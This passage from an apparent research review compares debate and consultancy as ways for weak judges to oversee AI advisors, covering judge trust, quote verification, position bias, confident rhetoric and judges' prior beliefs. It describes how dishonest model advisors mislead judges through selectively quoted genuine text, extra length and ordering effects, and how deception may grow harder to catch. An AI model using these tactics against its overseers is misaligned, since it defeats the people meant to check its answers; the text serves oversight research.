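Two further tests by Khan and colleagues suggest that model judges in particular trusted consultants too much. In the first, they ran consultancies of up to six rounds, with a model questioning the consultant between rounds. As the rounds went on, judges accepted fewer answers from both honest and dishonest consultants, and overall accuracy rose. A fall in b would have this effect. The researchers suspected that the questioning made judges less inclined to defer to the consultant, but extra rounds also bring in new evidence, so trust may not be the only thing that changed. Kenton and colleagues'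 null result for extra rounds is another reason for caution.

In the second test, GPT-4 Turbo judged each transcript several times and the majority verdict counted. This raised accuracy by 4 points with debate and lowered it by up to half a point with consultancy. Voting cancels random errors but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes on most readings. The result is consistent with the judge's errors in consultancy being largely systematic.

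### What judges knew about the odds

The right amount of trust depends on p, but the prompts that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues gave their model judges did not specify it. A judge could have assumed that half the consultants were right or that most were, and these assumptions would justify different verdicts in a borderline case.

Human judges could get a sense from experience of how often consultants defended wrong answers. Those who worked with Michael and colleagues saw the correct answer after every session and took turns as consultants. The workers recruited by Khan and colleagues judged 12 consultancies with feedback during training, enough to learn that consultants often defended wrong answers but too few to estimate the rate.

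Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random for each session so that judges couldn't exploit an even split between honest and dishonest consultants. If every judge had seen equal numbers of both, a judge who had agreed with the first few consultants would have had reason to doubt the next ones. Random assignment could give one judge more dishonest consultants than another, so the team calculated accuracy separately for the two kinds and averaged the results.

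Human judges who had seen consultants turn out to be wrong had reason to trust them less, which may explain some of the difference between human and model judges.

### When the advisor chooses the answer

In the open consultancies that Kenton and colleagues selected from their assigned ones, p is no longer 0.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferred answer was right on 88% of questions in tasks with a hidden text, 84% in text-only tasks without one, and 71% in the image task.

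For open debate, the researchers also reused existing sessions and labelled the debater on the model's preferred side the protagonist. The judges never knew that a consultant or protagonist had picked its own answer, so they couldn't adjust their trust.

On the hidden-text tasks, debate had beaten assigned consultancy, but open consultancy produced higher accuracy than open debate. The judges and their verdicts stayed the same, and only the selection of consultancies changed. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in the two open formats, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

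The overall scores don't show the large difference in how judges responded to wrong choices in open consultancy and open debate. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not, so they scored high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, they scored slightly worse when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong.

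A judge who is equally convinced by right and wrong answers adds nothing to the consultant's accuracy. Suppose such a judge accepts 90% of all answers from a consultant who is right 88% of the time. The judge's accuracy is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%. A judge who accepted every answer without reading the arguments would score 88%. The high score in open consultancy therefore came largely from the consultant's knowledge and little from the judge's discernment.

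Kenton and colleagues also compared open and assigned consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant was right, but less accurate in open consultancy when the consultant was wrong. The researchers attribute this to models choosing wrong answers mainly on hard questions, whereas experimenters assign them on easy and hard questions alike. If so, A(dishonest) from an assigned experiment overstates how well judges would catch an advisor's own mistakes.

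### Is an even split a fair test?

Critics of assigned consultancy argue that giving the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes the baseline artificially weak. The open results support them on one point: a 10-point lead over assigned consultancy doesn't predict a 10-point gain over an adviser who is usually right, and the gain could be zero or negative. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* limits its claim to the assigned setting, describing judges as less accurate under consultancy when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time.

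The defence is that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge catches rare errors. Suppose an advisor is right 99% of the time and the judge still has d = 1. Accuracy is then highest when trust is about 2.3. With that much trust, the judge scores just over 99% but catches only about 10% of the advisor's wrong answers. An unbiased debate judge would catch 84% of them but would also reject 16% of the right ones, so it would score 84% overall, well below the trusting judge.

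Those rare cases matter most when the judge provides a training signal, because each approved error rewards the model for making it. Kenton and colleagues raised this concern based on their open consultancy results. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained with human feedback may be right more than half the time, but they expected convincing falsehoods to become more common and harder to detect as models improve.

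Assigned consultancy simulates the worst case imperfectly, because the consultants were often reluctant or clumsy liars. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. They reduced this by rewriting the prompts and choosing the most plausible wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues likewise warned that honesty training may have made their dishonest advisors less effective. A model that had learned to deceive could be harder to catch than these consultants, so even the assigned test may overstate the judge's accuracy.

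Another option is the macro-F1 score, which Elasky and colleagues used with open consultancy. If an advisor is right 80% of the time, a judge who approves everything has 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.44, because the judge never identifies a wrong answer.

Publishing A(honest) and A(dishonest) separately would settle much of the dispute, because readers could apply the value of p that fits their situation. With the approximate figures of 88% and 60% for human consultants, consultancy would match debate's 84% if about 86% of consultants were right. This assumes that judges wouldn't change their behaviour and that consultants' own mistakes would be no harder to spot than assigned ones. With the same consultants, a judge who accepted every answer without reading it would score 86%, slightly higher than judges in either format.

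## Does quote verification help debate more than consultancy?

Quote verification could widen or narrow debate's lead over consultancy, but no experiment seems to show which. In the closest experiments, Khan and colleagues removed quotations from both formats and found that a model judge became less accurate in each, while Kenton and colleagues found that debate still beat consultancy on tasks with nothing to quote. Debate's advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on quote verification.

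### How the check works

In Khan and colleagues' version, an advisor puts tags around the words it wants to present as a quotation. Software then searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. It doesn't check text that is in ordinary quotation marks without tags. The judge sees the labels in the argument and is instructed to trust only verified quotations. On the human judges' screens, verified quotations were green and unverified ones yellow.

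The advisors also know about the check, because their instructions explain the labels and encourage them to point out when an opponent offers no quotations. The check can therefore expose invented quotations and also discourage advisors from inventing them.

Kenton and colleagues adopted the same system but asked for "passages" instead of "quotes". Models asked for quotes had often picked out only characters' speech, and extracted nothing from articles without characters.

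Michael and colleagues highlighted excerpts so that the judge knew they were quoted word for word. They also limited how much advisors could quote. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round, or about 45 words, so one round of debate could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

| Study | What the judge sees | Limit per debater turn | Limit per consultant turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
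| Michael and colleagues | Highlighted excerpts | 750 characters, of which 250 quoted | 1,500 characters, of which 500 quoted |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations labelled verified or unverified | 150 words in all | 300 words in all |
| Kenton and colleagues | Passages labelled verified or unverified | 150 words in all | 150 words in all |

In the self-play experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge also could read only the parts of the story that the advisors quoted. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had no single hidden text, so its consultants had to tag their evidence and give the source's web address. This raises the further question of whether the source is reliable, which doesn't come up with a story because the story is the only authority on its own plot.

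The three studies in the table gave debaters and consultants the same kind of quote verification, so their headline results can't show how much it contributes to debate's advantage over consultancy.

### What a match establishes

A verified quote shows that the words appear in the text in that order. The judge still doesn't know who says them, whether the speaker is sincere, what the next sentence says or whether the passage bears on the question. The software used by Khan and colleagues also ignores punctuation, so an advisor could turn a character's question into a statement and still have the quote marked as verified.

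The software can also err in the other direction, leaving a quotation unverified because of one innocent wrong word. To find real fabrications, Khan and colleagues used a looser test that counted a quotation as fake only if it was more than seven words long and had no overlap with the story's phrasing. GPT-4 Turbo, the advisor in the main experiment, produced fewer of these than weaker debaters did, and most of its quotations passed the exact check. Judges in that experiment were therefore more likely to be misled by real quotations used selectively than by invented ones.

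Even when quotations are verified, the judge can still have to decide what they mean, as in a sample debate published by Arnesen and colleagues. The question is why a family is travelling through space. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and the other says they want to make money. The second debater quotes the grandfather boasting about the hundred million dollars he made. The first replies that this is a personal grievance and not evidence of the family's purpose. The quotations are genuine, but each debater accuses the other of misreading a character's words.

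### A genuine quotation that misleads

Consider again the invented story of Captain Oduya, who turns her ship around because the distress call is fake but tells her crew that the problem is fuel. Suppose the text reads:

> "We don't have the fuel to land and leave again," Oduya told the crew. It was the first lie she had told them in eleven years.

The advisor who has to defend the fuel answer quotes only the first sentence. The software finds it in the story and labels it verified.

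In consultancy, the judge now knows that the captain really made the quoted statement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a long story usually contains something that seems to support a plausible wrong answer. Suppose advisors can find a quotation this good 90% of the time when their answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. A judge who began at 50% should then give the fuel answer a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, which is still close to guessing.

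In debate, the opponent quotes the second sentence, and the software verifies that quote too. The judge can then see that the fuel answer is wrong without having to trust either debater, because both sentences come from the story.

An opponent can also help the judge by failing to find a contradicting passage. Suppose opponents produce one 80% of the time when the fuel answer is wrong and never when it is right. If they produce none, the probability that the fuel answer is right rises from 60% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 88%. Michael and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why their consultants quoted more of the story than their debaters did. A debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with evidence.

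Without quote verification, the opponent can still write that the captain was lying, but the fuel advisor can reply that the opponent made the sentence up. Honest and dishonest debaters can both make that accusation, and the judge can't open the story to see who is right. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results, writing that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different version of the story and the judge would have no way to find out.

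A judge in consultancy can sometimes get the second sentence by asking for it. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study learned to ask consultants to expand particular quotations. If Oduya's consultant supplies a longer excerpt, the software can confirm that the two sentences appear together in the story. If the consultant refuses, the judge has a reason to be suspicious. But judges don't always know which quotation to expand. By the end of a session with human advisors, judges had seen an average of only 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies.

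### Why the check could favour either format

The Oduya example supports the hypothesis that verification helps debate more than consultancy. In debate, an opponent can supply missing context, and the check gives the judge reason to believe it. If the hypothesis is right, removing the check should lower accuracy more in debate than in consultancy.

It is also plausible that quote verification helps consultancy more. A consultant who invents a passage has no opponent to object, so the software may be the judge's only protection. In debate, an opponent can expose the invention by showing that it contradicts other details. The software would then partly duplicate the opponent's work, so removing it should hurt consultancy more than debate.

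The two hypotheses disagree about what an opponent can achieve without quote verification. When the text is hidden from the judge, the opponent can do little more than deny that a passage exists, which favours the first hypothesis. When the dispute is about a step in a calculation, the judge can redo the step, so a good objection may succeed without verification software.

The judge's starting accuracy also matters. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, consultancy scored only 4 points above chance in the main comparison, and debate scored 26 points above. If removing the check left the judge guessing in both formats, debate would lose 26 points and consultancy 4. Debate's lead would then depend entirely on the check, but the result wouldn't show that rebuttals were the reason, because consultancy had so little accuracy to lose. Human judges would be a better test because they scored well above chance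 in both formats.

The judges' mistakes suggest that opponents often fail to supply the missing context. Khan and colleagues found that the correct debater had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Often the debater didn't use a passage from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 26% of these debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. But judges got only 12% of debates wrong, so opponents may have done much better in the rest.

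The lack of a debate advantage with GPT-4 advisors in 2023 also fits the first hypothesis. Human debaters together quoted an average of 362 characters of new text per round, while GPT-4 debaters quoted only 127, so they supplied less verified context. But GPT-4 also quoted less as a consultant and lied clumsily, and either could have affected the gap between debate and consultancy.

### What happens when researchers remove or relabel quotations?

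Khan and colleagues ran the closest test, with GPT-4 Turbo as both advisor and judge. They tested three versions of both debate and consultancy, in which advisors could provide only quotations, only written arguments, or both, as in the main experiment.

In both formats, the judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations. The researchers attribute this to dishonest advisors being able to lie more easily when they don't have to quote. The judge did best with quotations alone, which suggests that the advisors' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

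Kenton and colleagues take these results as a criticism of the task. They argue that verified quotations seem to account for the judge's accuracy more than argument does, and that people overseeing a superhuman system may not have a tool for verifying quotations. This is a serious objection to treating the accuracy figures as evidence about argument, but it doesn't explain why debate beats consultancy, because advisors in both formats had the tool.

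The test also doesn't isolate the effect of verification. When advisors could only write arguments, the judge lost both the quotes from the story and the assurance that they were genuine, so some of the fall in accuracy may have come from having less evidence. To measure the effect of verification alone, researchers would have to let advisors keep quoting and remove only the verification labels.

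A second test by Khan and colleagues comes closer to this, but they ran it only in debate. They took finished transcripts for 150 questions and changed only the verification labels. In some copies they removed the labels, and in others they marked one debater's verified quotations as unverified. With the early judge prompt, accuracy stayed about the same in both cases because the model gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones.

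The researchers then rewrote the prompt to explain the verification system more explicitly. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when they marked the incorrect debater's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the correct debater's that way. The labels influenced the verdict, so a quotation checker's effect depends partly on the judge's instructions. Even so, the researchers noted that model judges sometimes accepted quotations they had been told not to trust.

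This second test shows that a judge can respond to labels, but not how useful accurate labels are, because the researchers deliberately made some of them false. It also doesn't measure any deterrent effect, since the advisors wrote their arguments expecting a check and may have invented less than they would have without one. The same relabelling might have had a larger effect in consultancy, where the judge has no second set of quotations to rely on.

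There is less evidence from human judges. In a survey during the trials by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. These judges probably paid attention to the verification labels, but the survey can't show whether the labels helped them more in one format than in the other.

### Tasks without a source text

Debate can have an advantage over consultancy without quote verification. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate beat assigned consultancy even on the tasks that had no hidden text.

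Elasky and Nakasako seem to draw a different conclusion in a post on the forum LessWrong. They write that debate shows promise when judges rely on quoted evidence but loses its advantage when judges can see the full context. This claim fits the comparison with an unaided judge but not the one with assigned consultancy.

Comparing the size of debate's lead on the two kinds of task can't isolate verification, though, because removing the source text also changes several other things:

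- The judge no longer depends on the advisors for the facts. It sees the same question as they do and may already know the answer.
- The judge can check some claims by reasoning. A step in a mathematical argument is open to inspection in a way that a claim about an unseen story is not.
- Wrong answers may be harder to defend, because advisors have no long story from which to pick supporting quotations.

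Any of these could change the gap between debate and consultancy. For example, an easily checked question might help the judge resist a dishonest consultant, which would shrink debate's lead even if verification had no effect.

Kenton and colleagues removed part of this problem by using the same graduate-level science questions in two tasks, only one of which included an expert's explanation for the advisors to quote.

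Even these two versions differ in more than verification. The expert's explanation gives the advisors knowledge they may have lacked. It also favours the honest advisor, who can quote the expert's reasoning, while a dishonest one has to find support in a text written to explain why another answer is right. The researchers say that the explanation makes the task much simpler. A third version would separate the two changes by letting the advisors read and quote the explanation without showing the judge any verification labels.

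The judge's mistakes also differed on tasks without a hidden text. The same team examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half about formal logic and half about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a reasoning error, and the honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. Only one of the 24 mistakes happened because the judge lacked verified outside information, so a quotation checker would have done little to help. The team didn't analyze mistakes in consultancy the same way.

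In some recent experiments, the second advisor checks the answer. Elasky and colleagues show the judge the problem and a proposed answer, and debate adds a critic whom they describe as closer to a verifier than to an advocate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a similar design for code and logic problems, in which the critic decides independently whether to agree with the answer. Removing this kind of verification would mean removing the critic, which turns the debate into consultancy. The design also includes a shorter debate in which the judge sees the critic's first speech but none of the later rebuttals. Comparing it with the full debate would show whether the initial check or the later exchange helps the judge more.

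### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test needs four conditions: debate and consultancy, each with and without verification labels. Advisors would quote from the text in all four, so the judge always sees the quoted evidence. The interaction effect would be the labels' effect in debate minus their effect in consultancy.

Researchers could remove the labels in two ways. They could hide them in finished transcripts, which would measure how much seeing the labels helps the judge. Or they could tell advisors that nobody will check their quotations and have them write new arguments, which would also measure any deterrent effect. If accuracy fell much more with the second method than with the first, the check would help mainly by discouraging fabrication. In consultancy, most of that drop in accuracy should occur when the advisor is dishonest.

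Another condition could test the missing-context explanation by automatically showing the judge the sentences before and after each quotation. Even without an opponent, the judge in the Oduya example would then see that the captain was lying. If debate's advantage comes largely from opponents who restore context, this aid should improve consultancy more than debate.

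## How do argument order, confident tone and prior beliefs sway judges?

Argument order, confident tone and prior beliefs can each change a verdict without adding evidence, but they don't affect debate and consultancy equally. Position bias seems to hurt debate more, which shrinks the debate advantage. Persuasive tone should hurt consultancy more, although no experiment seems to have tested it in both formats. Prior beliefs may hurt either format more. In an experiment on COVID-19 claims, debate's lead was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics.

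A judge deciding why Captain Oduya turned her ship around might favour the fuel answer because it is listed first or because its advisor spoke last. Either would be position bias. The judge might also be swayed because the fuel advisor writes at greater length and with more confidence. Or the judge might lean towards fuel before anyone has argued, after reading many stories about ships that run out of it.

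Both speaker order and answer order can matter in a debate, but only answer order can matter in consultancy, which has one speaker. A confident debater faces an opponent who may sound just as confident, whereas nothing offsets a consultant's tone. Prior beliefs sway judges in both formats. In consultancy, they add to the judge's trust in the consultant when the two agree and work against it when they disagree.

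### Position bias in model judges

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of debates between people on the website debate.org. They selected 1,300 debates so that each side opened equally often and, by audience vote, won equally often. The closing speaker had won half of these debates. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the closing speaker about 64% of the time and GPT-4 about 55%.

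The wording of the prompt introduced further biases. Both models favoured the side that the prompt listed second as a possible winner, and favoured some labels over others. When the researchers swapped the labels A and B, GPT-4 chose B both times in 36 debates and A both times in only 4. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before naming a winner didn't clearly help. The researchers suspect the explanation added a new bias that happened to run in the opposite direction.

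Kenton and colleagues also found position bias on questions with known answers, where accuracy can be checked, unlike in audience votes. They report that model judges often favoured one position, more strongly in debate than in other formats. The direction varies between models, so researchers using a newer model would need to measure its bias afresh. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken replies rather than debates, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the reply in the top position by about 5%.

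The effect of speaking order is harder to isolate when debaters take turns. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated moral and opinion questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. In the sequential debates, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying and had the last word. It won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. The judge may have favoured what it read last, but the second debater may also have argued better because it had more to respond to. Researchers can't separate these causes by swapping the speeches, because the replies would no longer make sense.

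### What position bias costs, and what swapping can fix

The signal-detection model from the discussion of advisor trust can also describe position bias. Suppose the judge adds a fixed amount c to the evidence for whichever answer is in the favoured position. If the order is random, the correct answer is in that position half the time, so:

debate accuracy = ½[Φ(d + c) + Φ(d − c)]

This is the earlier consultancy formula with position bias in place of trust. The table keeps d at 1 and compares debate with the 74% that a consultancy judge scores when trust is also 1.

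| Position bias (c) | Correct answer in favoured position | Wrong answer in favoured position | Debate accuracy | Debate advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 81% | 7 points |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 31% | 65% | −9 points |

A bias of 0.5 lowers debate accuracy by about 3 points. At a bias of 1, debate's advantage disappears, and above 1 consultancy does better. In the table, the consultancy judge has no position bias. If that judge also had a bias of 0.5 towards one place in the list of answers, consultancy accuracy would fall by less than 1 point, because trust already causes most of the errors. Debate's lead would then be about 8 points.

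A judge with d = 1 and a bias of 0.5 chooses the favoured position 62% of the time, which is close to GPT-3.5's rate for closing speakers. By this rough conversion, GPT-4's rate of 55% corresponds to a bias of about 0.2, which would lower debate accuracy by only half a point and barely change the debate advantage.

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time, and average the results. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. did this for most of their model-judged debates, and Carro et al. did it for their simultaneous debates.

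Averaging the accuracies from the two orders keeps a favorable order from inflating the result, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge who is right 93% of the time in one order and 69% in the other still averages 81%. This fits Kenton and colleagues' observation that using both orders reduced the variance of the position chosen but left its average unchanged. To recover the lost accuracy, researchers would have to combine the two readings into one verdict, for example by averaging the judge's probabilities for each answer. The biases would then cancel, and accuracy would return to 84%, or higher if the two readings also had different random errors.

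Prompting may make judges less sensitive to argument order. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments in a debate, and their performance depended on how early or late an argument appeared. Including worked examples with step-by-step reasoning in the prompt weakened this dependence.

### Does speaking order sway people?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story they hadn't read. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without added rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%.

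The gap is large, but speaking order may not be the cause. There were only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. The accuser of the real culprit opened in two stories and the opponent in the other two. Accuracy ranged from 29% in the hardest story to 72% in the easiest, so the truthful side may just have opened in easier stories. Separating order from difficulty would require running every story in both orders, though the researchers describe the design as balanced.

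Speaking order also matters when models debate without a judge. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. All the agents leaned further right early on when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. As *When Order Matters* (2026) points out, changing the order in such a debate changes what the later speakers write. Position bias means that a judge reacts differently to the same text when its order changes, so these results can't be used to estimate it.

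### Confident tone and length

The detective experiment was mainly about whether rhetoric sways judges, not about speaking order. The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways and left the other side's speeches alone. The rewritten side kept returning to the facts it had opened with, used a logical fallacy, added jargon, or argued at greater length. This side was sometimes the truthful one.

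On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The average may overstate the power of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The human judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, so they may have had little besides the rhetoric on which to base their verdicts.

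How much the rhetoric lowers accuracy depends on which debater uses it. In the signal-detection model, a shift of 8.6 points in an evenly balanced case corresponds to a bias of about 0.2. If the honest and the dishonest debater are equally likely to benefit, a judge with d = 1 still scores about 84%. If only the dishonest debater benefits, accuracy falls to 79%. Training would presumably push both debaters to use whatever works, in which case the effects would roughly cancel.

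In consultancy, rhetoric always favours the consultant's answer, so it acts like extra trust. Raising trust from 1 to 1.2 lowers the consultancy score from 74% to 70%. On these assumptions, rhetoric would widen the debate advantage from 10 points to 14. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues didn't include consultancy, so their experiment can't test this prediction.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) comes closer to testing confident tone, which was not one of the four techniques. One model writes a neutral explanation of the correct answer, another writes a confident and emotive case for a wrong answer, and a third chooses between them. The length limit varies from 30 to 300 words, and the order of the two texts is random. But the confident text is always the false one, so the design can't separate the effect of tone from that of content. The study also has no lone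 advisor for comparison.

For judges with a single advisor, the evidence on tone is indirect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared the language of messages from models and from people, but didn't vary tone while keeping content fixed. The comparison suggests that confident framing helps explain why the models were more persuasive, and that length or complexity alone doesn't explain it. Participants also followed deceptive models less as the experiment went on, but remained as willing to follow truthful ones. Practice may therefore partly protect judges in consultancy from deceptive advisors.

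Length is easier to control than tone. Khan and colleagues matched the total length of debates and consultancies because model judges had a strong bias towards longer arguments. Outside debate, *MTalk-Bench* measured a preference for longer replies, which was about 17% among model judges and 13% among people. Word limits remove this cue but don't restrict how confident advisors sound.

### Judges who already hold a view

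For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues picked 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that researchers had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant. Before receiving any advice, the judges recorded whether they thought the claim was true and how confident they were.

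A judge's general outlook doesn't determine their view of every specific claim. Someone who strongly supports masks could easily reject one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges with mainstream views were initially right only slightly more often than sceptics.

| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate advantage |
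| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. The groups differed in how consultancy affected them, with mainstream judges becoming less accurate and sceptics more accurate. By the session counts, mainstream judges were correct about 29% of the time when the consultant defended a false answer, compared with 47% for sceptics. When the consultant defended the right answer, mainstream judges were correct 86% of the time and sceptics 82%. People who doubt official accounts of COVID-19 may also be slower to believe a chatbot, which could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

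The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. A test of whether prior views changed the effect of the format gave p = 0.13. For sceptics alone, the main text gives p = 0.2 for debate's advantage over consultancy. A figure caption gives p < 0.01, but that value doesn't fit the number of sessions. Judges in the debate sessions were also slightly more accurate at the start. Allowing for this, debate improved accuracy by about 14 points more than consultancy for mainstream judges and by 2 points more for sceptics.

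A judge's first answer strongly influenced how the judge received a consultant's case. When consultants defended a false answer, judges who already believed it kept it in 81% of sessions, while judges who had started with the correct answer switched to the false one in 51%. Some of this difference may reflect the difficulty of the claims, since judges who started out right were probably assessing easier ones.

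Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Sceptics showed no significant difference. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 20 points when judges' confidence in their first answer was below 40% to 7 points when it was above 70%. When highly confident judges started out wrong, consultancy corrected them more often than debate did (42% against 33%), but this difference wasn't significant.

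Judges' final confidence was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 they would have received by always reporting 50%.

The team also asked GPT-4o to judge while playing people with the participants' demographics and beliefs. With debate, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without one. Personas raised the model's agreement with the human verdict from 52% to 65% in consultancy, but not in debate, where it agreed 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without.

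### When the judge knows the model's answer

Judges can also form a prior belief during oversight when they learn which answer the model prefers. Recchia and colleagues studied this using open consultancy. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that it was right on 75% of them.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after talking to a model. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. On average, the odds people assigned to the model's preferred answer roughly tripled in this half and rose about fivefold in the other. Those who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others,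 but the difference wasn't significant. Neither group was more accurate than the model itself, which scored 75%.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their research left them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Half the participants received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but the list made no significant difference. Both halves were about 74% accurate at the end, roughly what they would have scored by accepting every answer.

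Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants became surer of the answer whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This is plausible, but a wrong answer to a specialist question can contain many true statements, and confirming those could mislead even an impartial reader. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer averaged 73%, so seeing the answer had little effect on overall accuracy.

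These findings matter for debate because real overseers will often know, or guess, which answer the model under evaluation prefers. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. A judge who knows the preferred answer may defer to it in a debate too, which would reduce debate's advantage. Neither of their studies included debaters who replied to each other, so the studies don't show how much of this deference an opponent could undo.

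### What the debaters believe

Advisors' own beliefs can affect the verdict too. Carro and colleagues asked each model the same questions several times, in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model kept the same stance however the question was worded, and treated those stances as beliefs. In both debate and consultancy, models were more persuasive when they defended a stance they held. If this also applies to factual questions, a debater that believes a false answer will be harder to beat than one told to defend it without believing it.

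When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model, the model also often defended the judge's presumed view instead of its own. In open formats, a judge's prior beliefs could therefore influence which answer the advisor defends as well as how the judge receives it.

When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This contradicts the debate results, possibly because a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

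Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have favoured stances it shared with the debaters. Across repeated sessions on the same question, it chose the same stance about 85% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. The researchers took this as a sign that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its choices. One side of each question may instead have been easier to defend. The researchers didn't ask the judge for its opinion before it received advice, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

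## Does the gap change with the judge's ability and instructions?

Debate's advantage over consultancy changes with the judge's ability and instructions, but a stronger judge or a different prompt doesn't always change it in the same direction. In one 2024 experiment with hidden stories, stronger model judges scored higher than weaker ones with debate but about the same with consultancy. In 2026 experiments with code and logic problems, debate's lead ranged from zero to almost 16 points, and a simpler judge prompt roughly halved the lead in one case. Some of this variation is arithmetic, because there is little room for a gap when the judge's accuracy is close to chance or close to perfect.

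### Results by judge model

Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts on 400 questions to several model judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. Stronger judges were more accurate than weaker ones with debate but barely more accurate with consultancy, so the debate advantage grew with the judge's ability. The paper gives exact scores only for the strongest judge, GPT-4 Turbo. With that judge, debate's advantage was 22 points on the smaller set of questions that people also judged.

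The researchers also calculated how far each format moves a judge from its unaided score towards its score with the full story:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with advice − accuracy without advice) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy without advice)

For GPT-4 Turbo on the smaller set, this share is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, with debate and 13% with consultancy. On the larger set, debate's lead on this measure grew with the judge's ability, and consultancy's share shrank. Consultancy's share shrank because stronger judges made better use of the full story, while their consultancy scores barely changed.

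Weaker judges also struggled with long debates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo's did not. Extra rounds raised accuracy in consultancy, so a longer format would shrink debate's advantage, especially for a weak judge.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger judges tended to be more accurate in every format, including consultancy, on their hidden-text tasks. They don't say in the text whether debate's lead grew with the judge's ability. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned from GPT-4 Turbo scored 77% with debate and 68% with assigned consultancy, a 9-point advantage.

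For current models, Elasky and colleagues give a figure for each pairing of judge and advisor. The solve rates in the table are how often each model solved the problems by itself.

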